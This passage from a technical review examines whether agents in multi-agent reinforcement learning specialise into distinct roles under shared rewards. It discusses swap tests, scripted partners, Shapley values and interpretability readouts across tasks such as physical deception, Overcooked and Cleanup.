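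But MAPPO is not a value-based method, so applying this finding to the defenders is an inference. MAPPO adjusts action probabilities directly, and its training objective limits the benefit of changing them in any one update. In one MAPPO run on a foraging task, Khlifi and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's old and new policies stayed below 0.0001, which corresponds to an average shift of less than one percentage point in action probabilities. Such small changes make rapid churn like that seen in DQN unlikely in that run. However, they can add up over many updates, and even a tiny shift can change the most probable action when two actions are almost tied.

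The agents may also have been adapting to one another. Meli, Morasso and colleagues, in *What are you saying?*, trained agents on cooperative navigation and saw large drops in return after training had stabilised. They attribute the drops to each agent learning while the others change and observing only part of the situation. In physical deception, a learning adversary could also find a way to exploit the defenders' current behaviour, and they would then have to change their policies just to keep the same reward.

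Finally, the policies may have changed less than the curves suggest. Veronese and colleagues learned new rules at each checkpoint, so the distance could vary even between two recordings of the same trained networks. Recording one checkpoint several times and learning rules from each recording would show how large this variation is. Researchers could then continue training the defenders against an adversary that no longer learns. If the distance stopped changing, adaptation to the adversary would be the likely cause of the earlier changes. If it kept changing while the reward stayed flat, churn or a slow drift between equally good policies would be more likely.

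### Why the tasks might differ

If the contrast between the tasks is real, it may be because either robot can do the warehouse work, while guarding the goal and guarding the decoy are fixed jobs, though this is conjecture. Whichever robot is beside a requested shelf should usually fetch it, and both robots need to know how to load, carry and return shelves. They can divide the deliveries by being in different places. Training may therefore lead them to similar policies.

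In physical deception, the two jobs are the same in every episode. If one defender happens to be slightly more likely to cover one landmark, it becomes more useful for its partner to cover the other, so a small difference could grow as it does in the Specialisation Game. But the least-travel rule shows that the defenders don't need different policies to divide these jobs.

Semantic distance could also miss a lasting difference between the two defenders' policies. The vocabulary cannot describe always taking the landmark listed first, so if only one defender did this, their extracted rules might still look alike.

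The conjecture would be more credible if the contrast persisted when agents in both tasks had separate networks and the analysis controlled for chance, rare contexts and interchangeable moves. If the warehouse robots' policies stayed very different with separate networks, parameter sharing would explain their original convergence better than the nature of the work.

### What the result establishes

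The study shows that, in five training runs, the rules extracted from two defenders with the same reward often prescribed different actions in the same logical contexts. Under the same procedure, the distance between the warehouse robots' rules fell, so the method does not always produce this result. That makes a real difference between the defenders' policies plausible, but the method could still have produced much of the distance. The distance also does not show where either defender went, so it cannot establish that they covered different landmarks.

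## Is there direct evidence that agents commit to different targets?

There is direct evidence that agents commit to different targets in cooperative navigation, though it dates from 2018. Matiisen and colleagues recorded which agent covered which landmark over thousands of episodes, then tested how well each agent did when only one landmark was free. In physical deception, researchers have shown that the defenders usually cover both landmarks, but not that each defender has its own landmark.

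An agent is committed to a target if it goes there in most episodes and would still go there if the team needed it elsewhere. To show commitment, researchers need a record of where each agent goes and a test in which going to its usual target no longer helps.

### Who covered which landmark

Matiisen and colleagues trained three agents on cooperative navigation with the standard version of MADDPG, in which each agent has its own network. After 100,000 training episodes, they recorded another 4,000. In 48% of those episodes, each landmark was covered by exactly one agent. In that 48%, the agents covered the landmarks as follows:

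| | Covered by agent 1 | Covered by agent 2 | Covered by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landmark 1** | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| **Landmark 2** | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| **Landmark 3** | 1% | 0% | 99% |

Only one mixture of assignments fits these numbers, apart from rounding. In 74% of the successful episodes, each agent covered the landmark with its own number. In 25%, agents 1 and 2 swapped landmarks, and in 1%, agents 1 and 3 did. The team hardly ever used the other three possible assignments. Agent 3 almost always covered landmark 3, while agents 1 and 2 divided the other two landmarks more flexibly.

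Landmark 3 is the landmark that comes third in the agents' observations. The simulation places the landmarks at random in each episode, so agent 3 had learned to head for whichever landmark came third, not for a fixed place on the field.

Identical policies could hardly have produced this table. If the agents had divided the landmarks according to where they stood, random starting positions would have given each agent each landmark about a third of the time. Leaving out the unsuccessful episodes doesn't explain the pattern either, because agents without preferences would have used all six assignments in the successful ones. But the table doesn't show where the agents went in the 52% of episodes that were unsuccessful, so their preferences may have been weaker or stronger overall.

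The percentages come from a single training run. Matiisen and colleagues trained with five random seeds and report a similar pattern in every run.

### What happens when only one landmark is free

Agent 3 might have gone to landmark 3 only because its teammates kept leaving it free. To find out, Matiisen and colleagues paired each trained agent with two scripted partners, each of which always went straight to a fixed landmark. The trained agent had to cover the one that remained. They ran 4,000 episodes for each combination of agent and free landmark, and counted the episodes in which the team covered all three:

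| | Success with agent 1 | Success with agent 2 | Success with agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landmark 1 free** | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| **Landmark 2 free** | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| **Landmark 3 free** | 3% | 2% | 78% |

When the scripted partners left an agent's favourite landmark free, each agent succeeded more often than the original team, which had a 48% success rate. This is probably because the scripted partners were more reliable than trained ones. When they left a different landmark free, success averaged 14%. Agent 3's success rate fell from 78% to 5% or less, so it was not simply taking whichever landmark its partners had left.

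The preferences varied in strength. Agents 1 and 2 could sometimes take each other's landmarks, as they had in a quarter of the successful episodes with their usual teammates. Neither could take landmark 3, which agent 3 had almost always covered.

Agent 3 did well with scripted partners when landmark 3 was free, so the fact that scripted partners move differently from trained ones can't alone explain its failures. Agent 3 had rarely seen a teammate sitting on landmark 3, and its network may have responded badly to that situation, which could explain them. The success rate also doesn't show where agent 3 went when it failed, so a record of its final positions would help. If it stood beside the partner already on landmark 3, it was fully committed to that landmark, but if it wandered around the field, it had only failed to learn an alternative.

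### Training agents without favourites

Matiisen and colleagues saw these preferences as a fault, because an agent that can work only with its training partners isn't much use in a new team. They tried three changes to the training.

In the first, they shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each episode. The order determines where each teammate's position appears in an agent's observation, so an agent could no longer rely on the teammate listed first to take a particular landmark. Agents trained this way did about equally well with trained and scripted partners.

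The second change was to use one network for all three agents, so they could not each have a different favourite. This improved results with scripted partners, but teams with a shared network did much worse than the original agents when playing with their own trained teammates. Fixed preferences may have made coordination easier to learn, although sharing a network also changes training in other ways.

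The third change gave each position in the team an ensemble of several policies, so each agent trained with more varied partners. Lowe and colleagues had suggested this method in 2017. Ensembles improved results with trained partners but not with scripted ones. One possible reason is that all the policies in an ensemble learned to prefer the same landmark, because the other two ensembles kept leaving it free. This is a guess, since Matiisen and colleagues did not report each policy's preferences.

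These results show that the training method affects whether a team's members develop fixed targets, even when the task and reward stay the same. We therefore can't assume that the defenders in Veronese and colleagues' study, which were trained with MAPPO on a different task, also developed fixed targets.

### Can a teammate's target be read from the network?

Matiisen and colleagues used a linear readout to predict teammates' targets. For each landmark, the readout multiplies each hidden unit's value by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. The landmark with the highest score is the prediction. They fitted a separate readout for each of the 25 time steps and tested it on a held-out quarter of the episodes.

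This analysis used the agents trained in shuffled order because the original agents were too predictable. A readout that always predicted "landmark 3" for the original agent 3 would be right in 99% of the successful episodes without using any information from the hidden layer.

For these shuffled agents, predictions from the first hidden layer were 50 to 70% accurate, compared with 33% by chance. Predictions from the second hidden layer and from the raw observations were less accurate. All the information in the first layer comes from the observations, but the layer puts it into a form that a weighted sum can use.

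Matiisen and colleagues' conclusion that the agents learned to model each other's intentions is generous. The networks had no memory and observed teammates' positions but not their velocities, so any prediction had to come from the agents' current positions. Predictions were more accurate than chance even at the first time step. An agent that starts beside a landmark is more likely to end up there, so a hidden layer could support these predictions by comparing distances, without representing anything like an intention.

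The readout also doesn't show that an agent used the information, since later layers may not use it. Predictions from the agents' actions were no more accurate than chance, but this could happen even if the agents did use the information. For example, if an agent goes left to reach the only free landmark, we can't tell from "left" which landmark its teammate has taken unless we also know where the landmarks are.

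A more recent experiment shows why readouts need careful interpretation. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to make soup in the game Overcooked. The agents' partners varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and each agent could choose which job its partner did. Linear readouts of the agent's memory predicted the partner's speed at each job no better than chance at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the episode went on.

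The signal was much weaker in agents that could not assign jobs, so networks seem more likely to represent the information when they can use it. But the readouts also improved over the episode for agents trained with only one partner, whose speed never varied. Their memory held some of the information even though training gave them no reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones.

Mon-Williams and colleagues looked for a partner's abilities, not its target. The partner's policy was fixed and the learning agent assigned its job, so the experiment doesn't show how two learners come to prefer different jobs. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the work instead of keeping to a fixed commitment.

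To test whether an agent uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the agent behaves differently. In cooperative navigation, they could shift the hidden values in the direction that the readout associates with "my teammate is going to landmark 1", then check whether the agent changes course. Poupart and colleagues recommend several such methods for teams of agents, including activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. They also suggest using sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity with many features, only a few of them active at once, to find agents with similar roles. They propose these methods for future research and report no experiments.

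### Do defenders have their own landmarks?

In physical deception, most of the evidence concerns the defenders as a pair. The MADDPG defenders that Milani and colleagues trained covered both landmarks in 79 to 93% of episodes, depending on the adversary. Neither this result nor the 94% that Lowe and colleagues reported in 2017 shows which defender went to which landmark.

The decision trees that Milani and colleagues extracted from their defenders look more informative. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as whether the goal is more than a certain distance to the left. In the main comparisons, the trees were limited to four questions per decision, so they left out much of what the networks did.

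Both extraction methods build on VIPER, an earlier algorithm for single agents. VIPER lets a tree play, records the action the neural network would have taken in each situation the tree reached, and trains a new tree on those actions. It gives more weight to situations where a bad action would lose a lot of reward. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The first method, IVIPER, does this separately for each defender, whose partner is still the neural network. The second, MAVIPER, trains the trees together. It collects situations by having the trees play with each other, and grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a question to one tree, it predicts which of the finished trees would choose the same action as their networks in each situation. It then drops the situations in which too few would, so the trees are trained on the ones they can handle well together.

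Against five kinds of adversary, the defenders covered both landmarks at these rates:

| Defenders | Both landmarks covered |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | 79–93% |
| Trees grown together (MAVIPER) | 76–79% |
| Trees grown separately (IVIPER) | 32–34% |
| Trees trained by plain imitation | 19–26% |

The separately grown trees failed mainly when paired with each other. When one defender used a tree and the other a neural network, trees from either method with a maximum depth of six kept more than 75% of the original team's success. The neural partner can presumably make up for the tree's mistakes by going to whichever landmark is left open. Two trees that were each grown with a neural partner can't make up for each other's mistakes in this way.

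The inputs the trees used fit this explanation. Both separately grown trees relied mostly on the goal's position, so both defenders probably tended to go there. The jointly grown trees focused on different targets. When Milani and colleagues removed either of MAVIPER's two main changes, the trees did worse, especially as a pair.

The joint method may have created the division of landmarks seen in the trees, so the neural defenders didn't necessarily divide them the same way. The method favours trees that work well together, and when each tree is limited to a few tests, giving each its own target is an efficient way to cover both landmarks. The networks could have been more flexible. Milani and colleagues also seem to have extracted all their trees from a single trained team, so repeating the extraction doesn't show whether other pairs of defenders would divide the landmarks this way.

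The adversary's results are weak evidence that one defender always guarded the goal, a habit that an adversary can exploit. The neural adversary reached the goal in 62% of episodes against the neural defenders, and Milani and colleagues take success rates above 50% as a sign that an adversary is getting information from the defenders. But they count an episode as a success if the adversary gets close to the goal at any time step, so an adversary could beat 50% by visiting one landmark and then the other, without learning anything from the defenders.

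Determining whether a pair of defenders split up requires a record of their positions, because the team's reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays. A pair can therefore earn a high reward without splitting up. When Milani and colleagues replaced one defender with a decision tree that could apply up to six tests, plain imitation earned the highest reward of any method, but MAVIPER's trees covered both landmarks more often.

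### Changing what an agent believes about its team

Some researchers have built networks whose internal signals are easier to interpret and change. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents to estimate a set of named concepts, such as a teammate's position, and then choose an action from those estimates alone. Researchers can test whether an agent relies on a concept by replacing its estimate of that concept with a fixed value and measuring the loss of reward.

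This test distinguished two kinds of team in a cooking game with ingredients and tools on both sides of the kitchen. In the first, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while its teammate fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Replacing the agents' estimates about each other severely reduced their reward. In the second, each agent made soup on its own side, and the same change did not reduce the reward.

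In a finer test, the agents that worked together relied on which way their teammate was facing and on no other information about it. When Grupen trained new agents without that concept, they relied on whether the teammate was holding soup instead. So the signal agents use to coordinate may be a convention they happened to settle on, and a readout of the teammate's target could miss it.

Grupen also used the method on a game of capture the flag. One agent on the red team lost reward only when Grupen changed its estimates about itself, the opposing attacker or its own flag. Its teammate was affected by changes to its estimates about both flags and all the other agents. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and watching them play confirmed it. This is direct evidence of different roles, but only for one team at one point in training. The team's strategy was still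 changing, so the roles may not have lasted.

In another experiment, Grupen trained three pursuers to catch a single evader. When the pursuers could not observe each other, each committed to a different position and always caught the evader from that side. These fixed positions worked when the pursuers were at least as fast as the evader but failed when their speed fell to 80% of the evader's. Pursuers that could observe each other still favoured particular sides but adjusted as they went, and they succeeded even at half the evader's speed.

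In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents played a simulated two-against-two game, and each agent's network predicted a concept called Target. When the researchers forced both teammates to have the same Target, the team won less often. This is good evidence that the concept affected what the agents did and that having different targets helped. It doesn't show that either agent had a lasting preference, because agents that chose new targets in every game could have produced the same result.

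### Comparing values and mapping destinations

Two other recent studies looked inside trained teams but did not test whether any agent keeps to one target. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces QCoFr, a value-decomposition method. To see how much the agents differed, Xu and colleagues gave them the same observation and compared the values their networks assigned to the possible actions. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional. The similarity was close to 1 for two older methods, VDN and QMIX, and consistently lower for QCoFr. Xu and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a sign of more specialised agents.

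But cosine similarity is a poor guide to what agents would do. If one agent values two actions at 10 and 9, and another values them at 9 and 10, the similarity is 0.99, although the agents prefer different actions. If two agents value three actions at (1, −0.5, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0), the similarity is only 0.37, although both prefer the first action.

Agents with different preferences can still choose the same target. Xu and colleagues show moments from a StarCraft battle in which five allied units fight six enemies. In these examples, the QCoFr agents had more varied values than the VDN and QMIX agents, yet several of them attacked the same enemy together while a badly damaged one withdrew. The VDN and QMIX agents often spread their attacks over several enemies.

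Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, studied robots trained to spread out inside a shape, such as a star or the letter B. They placed a virtual robot, invisible to the others, at each point on the field and recorded the reward the trained critic predicted from there. At first, the predicted reward was highest in the empty centre of the shape. As robots filled the centre, the peak moved towards the edge.

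This suggests how robots can spread out without having fixed places, since a location becomes less attractive once other robots occupy it. But the map shows where a hypothetical robot would do well, not which robot goes to which part of the shape. Each robot was also rewarded for its own position, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared rewards.

Researchers could test for commitment in physical deception by making a similar map with the defenders' policy networks. They could hold one defender still at a landmark, place a virtual defender at each point on the field, and record which way each of the two trained networks would move it. They would repeat this with the stationary defender at the other landmark, and for many arrangements of the field. If one network always moved the virtual defender towards the goal and the other always moved it towards the decoy, even when a partner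 was already there, the defenders would be committed to different targets. If both networks moved it towards whichever landmark was free, the defenders would be dividing the work by position.

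## When is a real difference a division of labour?

Two agents whose policies really differ have not necessarily divided the work. One agent may do everything while the other idles. They may have failed to coordinate, they may have different information or abilities, or they may have picked up different habits that don't affect the reward. These explanations predict different results when researchers change who is in the team, so such experiments can distinguish them where a measure of policy distance cannot.

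### Other reasons for agents to differ

Under a shared reward, an idle agent receives as much reward as a working one. Suppose one cook in a kitchen learns to make soup before its partner does. The partner is also rewarded for each soup, so training may reinforce whatever the partner was doing at the time, including standing still. The two cooks would then have very different policies but no division of labour, because one cook does all the work.

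Agents that have failed to coordinate can also have different policies. For example, two robots that must pass each other in a corridor will block each other if one always keeps to its left and the other to its right. They would do better with the same policy, so their difference is a fault.

Differences in ability can make agents behave differently even when they share a network. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams of StarCraft units to reduce the enemy's total health to zero. One network controlled every unit, yet the researchers saw the units specialise by type, with stalkers attacking from a distance and zealots fighting at close range. This is a sensible way to divide a battle, but it follows from what each type of unit can do and didn't require identical agents to take on different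 roles.

Differences in information have a similar effect. Khlifi and colleagues point out that football defenders with identical roles may respond differently because each observes something different. Researchers can check for either cause by giving both agents the same body and observations and seeing whether the difference disappears.

Some differences cost nothing, such as a preference for one of two equally fast routes to the same landmark.

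Counting actions can be a misleading way to spot an idler. Khlifi and colleagues recorded how often each agent used each action, and found that the best-performing warehouse robots relied heavily on action 0. In their foraging task, action 0 means doing nothing. If it means the same in the warehouse, robots that deliver well also spend much of their time doing nothing. So an agent that often waits may be useless or may be waiting for the right moment.

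### The swap test

Researchers can copy a trained network as often as they like, so they can build teams that never played together in training. Suppose training produced a team of two agents, A and B. A swap test compares that team, AB, with a team of two copies of A and a team of two copies of B. The rewards in this example are invented:

| | AB | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complementary roles** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
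| **B is an idler** | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| **Interchangeable agents** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Failed coordination** | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If the roles are complementary, the mixed team beats both teams of copies. If B is an idler, replacing it with a second worker does no harm and may help a little, while a team of two idlers earns nothing. Interchangeable agents earn 10 in any combination. The corridor robots do badly only when A meets B, because two robots that both keep left, or both keep right, can pass each other.

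The mixed team has to beat the better of the two teams of copies, not just their average. The average of AA and BB is 5 for the complementary pair and 5.5 for the pair with an idler, so comparing AB with the average would make the two cases look almost the same.

Detecting a small difference in average reward between teams takes many episodes. If the reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3, and researchers run 20 episodes per team, the standard error of the difference between two teams is about 0.95, so they could not reliably distinguish an average reward of 10 from one of 11. With 200 episodes per team, the standard error falls to 0.3. Starting every team from the same set of positions would usually reduce it further.

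Equal rewards show that the team does not depend on the difference between the two policies. The agents may still do different work in each episode. For example, two defenders that follow the least-travel rule cover different landmarks, and so do two copies of either one.

Researchers can also swap the positions of A and B within the same team. If the positions are alike, the swap should not affect the reward, even if A and B are perfect specialists, because the team still has one of each. If the positions differ, the swap helps show whether a role comes from the policy or the position. For example, two cooks at different workstations may each do whatever their station requires, in which case they will swap jobs when they swap stations.

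In physical deception, the two defenders' places are alike except to the adversary, which observes the defenders in a fixed order. Suppose the first defender usually guards the goal and the adversary has learned to follow it. If the defenders swap places, the adversary will follow the wrong one and the defenders' reward will rise, even though they do the same jobs as before. A swap test on this task should therefore record which landmarks the defenders cover as well as the reward.

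### When a copy is an unfamiliar partner

The main objection to the swap test is that AA may fail only because A has never had a partner like itself. If A has always guarded the goal while B guarded the decoy, A has rarely seen another defender at the goal, and its network may respond badly when it does. A and B may also have developed a private convention, such as a movement that each uses as a cue. A second copy of A would not give the cue the first responds to, so the team could fail even if A and B do the same job.

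Scripted partners can help show whether a team fails because nobody does a job or because the partner is unfamiliar, as they did in cooperative navigation. Researchers could pair defender A with a scripted defender that always goes to the decoy, then with one that always goes to the goal. Apart from their destinations, both would move in the same way, and they would be equally new to A. If A does well with the first and badly with the second, A probably guards the goal and does not switch. If A does badly with both, it may be unable to work with unfamiliar partners.

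When the scripted partner goes to the goal, A is still in a situation it has rarely met. Researchers could address this more directly by keeping the original A fixed, putting a copy of A beside it and training only the copy. They should also stop the adversary from learning, so that any change in reward comes from the copy.

Suppose AA's reward starts at 5. If it rises to 10 while the copy still goes to the goal as often as before, unfamiliarity was the problem and the team never needed a decoy guard. If it rises to 10 only as the copy starts going to the decoy, the team needed someone to do B's job. If the reward does not rise, the result is unclear, because the copy may have failed to learn. As a control, researchers should give B the same amount of extra training beside the fixed A, since more practice might raise the reward of any pair.

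An easier option is to pair goal guards from different training runs with each other, and then with decoy guards from other runs. No agent would have trained with its partner, so unfamiliarity alone would not favour either kind of pair. If goal guards still did better with decoy guards, this would be good evidence that the roles are complementary.

### Language models with assigned roles

In one swap test, a team of language models went from solving nearly every problem to solving almost none. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models to work together on planning, games, coding and mathematics. In the planning task, Plan-Path, a pair has to find a route across a 10-by-10 grid. The tool agent writes a Python program that prints a list of moves. The plan agent checks the program and its output, then decides on the final list.

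With a separate policy for each job, the pair solved 96% of problems. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two policies, success fell to 6%, about the same as a single untrained model (5%). They conclude that the models had learned "distinct and complementary functions".

The experiment shows that the policies were not interchangeable, but the researchers had assigned the roles. Both models started from the same base model, and each had a prompt describing its job and a fixed turn in the workflow. Training then made each model good at its assigned job.

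The reward was not fully shared either. Each model received the team's reward plus a private reward for its own part of the work. In Plan-Path, most of the plan agent's private reward depended on choosing a move along a shortest path, while most of the tool agent's depended on not moving away from the goal. Zhao and colleagues added the team and private rewards with equal weight, and each had a maximum of 1. Half of the highest possible reward was therefore private, and the private share could be larger when the team reward was low.

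Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, in which the team reward depended only on solving the problem and the private reward only on using the right format. Success in Plan-Path fell slightly, from 93% to 89%. The 93% matches their result for a larger model that used one policy for both jobs, so this test probably used a single policy too and doesn't show whether separate policies would specialise under the simpler reward.

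Exchanging the policies changes both jobs, so it doesn't show which job made the team fail. One of the models may just have answered in the wrong format, since the tool agent has to write a program that prints only a list of moves, while the plan agent has to put its list after a particular marker. Using the tool agent's policy for both jobs would change only the planning job, and using the plan agent's policy for both would change only the programming job. Zhao and colleagues do not report these tests, which would show whether the team needs both policies.

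In the main comparison, a single policy that received both prompts solved 96% of Plan-Path problems, and separate policies solved 97%. The prompt works like an agent ID because it specifies which job the shared network should do. The drop to 6% therefore shows how narrowly the separate policies had specialised, not that the task required separate policies.

Separate policies helped more in coding, where one model writes a program and the other writes tests for it, than in mathematics, where one model solves problems with code and the other reasons without it. With the smaller of the two models that Zhao and colleagues used, separate policies solved 24.0% of problems on the LiveCodeBench coding test, and a shared policy solved 20.9%. On OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, the shared policy did better, by 39.6% to 35.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two mathematics jobs overlap more,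 and that the model using code benefits from the other model's training data. Separate policies were slightly ahead on one other mathematics exam and behind on another.

Training the models together mattered far more than giving them separate policies. The two Plan-Path agents, trained separately, solved 11% and 14.5% of problems on their own, and only 16% when Zhao and colleagues combined them. Two agents can therefore have different skills and still do poorly as a team, so showing a division of labour takes evidence from the team's results as well as from the policies.

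### One training method, different kinds of team

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) provides a better test of what a shared reward does. Mao and Perrault gave the agents no role labels and trained each one on the team's total reward. All the agents used the same frozen language model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Each agent chose from a menu of short tasks, such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt", and a conventional program worked out the individual moves.

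For each update, Mao and Perrault ran several episodes and compared each episode's team reward with the average. When an episode scored above average, all the choices each agent had made in it became more likely, whether or not those choices had helped. Agents can specialise this way because different choices become more likely in each adapter. They can also learn to idle, because an agent that waits while its partner does well gets the same credit as the partner.

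#### Cleaners and eaters

In a game called Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river. The team earns reward only by eating apples, but apples grow back only while the river is clean enough. After training, three agents ate nearly all the apples and three cleaned the river without eating any. The seventh hardly moved, so one team may contain both specialists and an idler.

Mao and Perrault report about 57 to 60 apples for each eater, which adds up to at least 171. But they give the whole team's average as 93 per episode, and don't explain the difference. The counts may cover more than one episode or come from an unusually good one. Either way, the counts are better evidence of a split between cleaners and eaters than of the team's exact output.

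When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged only 0.1 apples. It sometimes did well briefly during training, but then lost the ability. But separate adapters alone were not enough to produce a division of labour. When agents had to write out their chosen task instead of picking it from a menu, all seven ate apples, and the biggest eater changed from episode to episode.

The rules of Cleanup make complementary roles very likely, since someone has to clean and someone has to eat. Mao and Perrault did not test teams of copies of one agent, though, and a team of seven eaters might not run out of apples for good. Agents can choose "eat apple" only when an apple is in view, so eaters in a bare orchard would have to choose something else, and some might clean the river.

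#### A worker and an idler?

The same training method produced a very different team in Overcooked, where two cooks make and deliver onion soup. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the cooks work in separate halves, each with everything needed to make soup. One trained cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps. The other chose to wait about 72% of the time. Neither passed anything to the other, and the team averaged 6.8 deliveries per episode.

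When Mao and Perrault ran each cook alone, one made 4 deliveries and the other made 2. Together, the two made 6.8. Mao and Perrault call the pair a worker and an idler, but if the second cook had contributed nothing, the pair should have made about 4 deliveries, as the first cook did alone. Their total is much closer to 6, the sum of the two solo results, which better fits two cooks working separately at different speeds.

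The solo results are inconclusive because Mao and Perrault report no spread for them, and a cook may work less well alone only because it always trained with a partner. The 72% is a share of choices rather than time, so it doesn't show how much of the episode the second cook spent waiting. Recording which cook made each delivery would show whether the second cook was contributing.

Mao and Perrault also trained cooks in a kitchen called Forced Coordination, where one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The pair made 7.57 deliveries on average. Each cook made none when alone, because the layout makes that impossible however well a cook is trained. The pair's deliveries are the evidence of coordination, since making soup required passing onions across the counter.

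The cooks in Forced Coordination have complementary jobs, but their different equipment could be the only reason. If they swapped sides and each did the other's old job equally well, one policy would be enough for both. Mao and Perrault don't report such a swap.

#### Waiting as a useful job

In a third game, Commons Harvest, waiting helps preserve the team's food supply. Seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch dies for good once its last apple is gone. The untrained model, choosing from the same menu, used up all six patches by about step 200 of 400. After training, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, and an average of 2.5 patches survived to the end. The number of apples rose from 77 to 98.

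A claim that an agent contributes to the team needs to state what would take its place. If researchers removed an agent that was waiting, the team might harvest just as much as before. If they replaced it with a copy of a harvester, the patches might run out sooner and the team might earn less. The waiting agent would then be more useful than another harvester, but no more useful than having no agent there.

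Mao and Perrault's results show that the same method and the same kind of shared reward can produce different relationships between agents. The broader differences between the games recurred across five runs and four base models. But Mao and Perrault checked who did which job in only one training run, so their results don't show how often training would produce three cleaners, or a cook that mostly waits.

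### Measuring each agent's contribution

The simplest measure of an agent's contribution is how much reward the team loses without it. If a pair earns 10 and A alone earns 4, then B's contribution is 6. This measure identifies an idle agent, since the team loses no reward without it, but it can give misleading totals. If the pair earns 10 and each agent alone earns 0, the team loses 10 when either one is removed, so their contributions add up to 20. If either agent could earn 10 alone, the team loses nothing when one is removed, so both appear to contribute nothing.

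The Shapley value solves the problem of totals. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, measures how much each adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For two agents, A's value is

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)],

where v is the reward that a group earns and ∅ is the empty team. The first part is what A adds if it joins first, and the second is what it adds if it joins after B. The agents' values always add up to what the whole team earns beyond an empty team.

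The following pairs are invented, and an empty team earns 0 in each case. The last column is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), the extra reward from having both agents in the team:

| | A alone | B alone | Together | Shapley values of A and B | Extra from being together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each needs the other** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| **Either is enough** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | −10 |
| **Separate work** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5, 5 | 0 |
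| **B idles** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10, 0 | 0 |

Shapley values identify the idler but cannot distinguish the other three pairs. To tell those apart, researchers need the rewards used to calculate the values. Even these rewards don't show whether A and B have different jobs, which only the swap test can reveal. Two identical movers who can lift a piano only together also need each other, but a team of two copies of either mover would do just as well.

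Shapley values calculated from Mao and Perrault's results credit the first cook in Asymmetric Advantages with 4.4 deliveries and the second with 2.4. Together the cooks make only 0.8 more deliveries than the total they make separately, and that difference could be noise. In Forced Coordination, each cook's value is about 3.8, and all 7.57 deliveries depend on having both cooks. These values support Mao and Perrault's claim that the cooks coordinated in Forced Coordination but hardly did in Asymmetric Advantages, though they also suggest that the second cook in Asymmetric Advantages, whom Mao and Perrault call an idler, was responsible for about a third of the deliveries there.

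Larger teams require many more tests, because a full calculation needs the reward of every possible group of agents. A team of seven has 128 such groups, counting the empty one. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team.

Removing an agent is also difficult because the remaining defender's network takes its partner's position as an input, so researchers still have to supply one. A motionless defender on the decoy could still help deceive the adversary, while one in a corner might not. Researchers should say what they put in the missing agent's place and try more than one option.

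### Effects on a teammate's choices

Rewards can show that an agent matters without showing how it affects the others. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a measure of this influence that doesn't need the reward, called Intended Cooperation Values. It works as follows:

1. All agents choose their actions for the current time step.
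2. The method applies those actions one at a time, in a random order.
3. After each action, it gives the new situation to the policies of the agents whose actions have not yet taken effect, and measures how their probabilities have changed.
4. It averages the changes over many orders and time steps.

One version measures certainty, which for an agent with K possible actions is log K minus the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. A teammate that gives each of four moves a probability of 25% has a certainty of 0. If another agent's move changes these probabilities to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the teammate's certainty rises to about 0.64 bits, and the agent that moved gets the credit.

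Selmonaj and colleagues tested this on a foraging task in which several agents must surround an apple and pick it up at the same time. In one example, when an agent moved into position below an apple, its teammates became more certain of what to do and the networks' estimates of future reward rose. Over 500 episodes, the agents generally benefited their teammates by making them more certain.

A second version measures agreement by putting two agents' policies in the same situation and comparing their action probabilities, first from one agent's position and then from the other's. In the foraging task, Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that one of the three agents followed different strategies from the others despite having an identical role. If they are right, the policies differed without there being a division of labour.

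Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in certainty may be a positive or a negative contribution. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain of what to do when predators came close, presumably because it had to flee, but its expected reward fell. Influencing another agent also isn't the same as having a role. One cook may make another more certain of its next move by passing it an onion, which helps, or by blocking a doorway, which hinders.

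Averages can also hide influence. In simulated football matches, the players' average effect on the player with the ball was close to zero, although teammates made that player more decisive just before one of the goals. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret the low average as a sign that the player with the ball was hard to disturb, but helpful and harmful effects could also have cancelled out.

Intended Cooperation Values are most useful for finding the moments when one agent affects another. Researchers can then examine those moments for a hand-off, a signal or an obstruction. To decide whether two agents have divided the work, they still need to know what each agent did and how much reward the team would have received with another agent in its place.

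### Matching results to explanations

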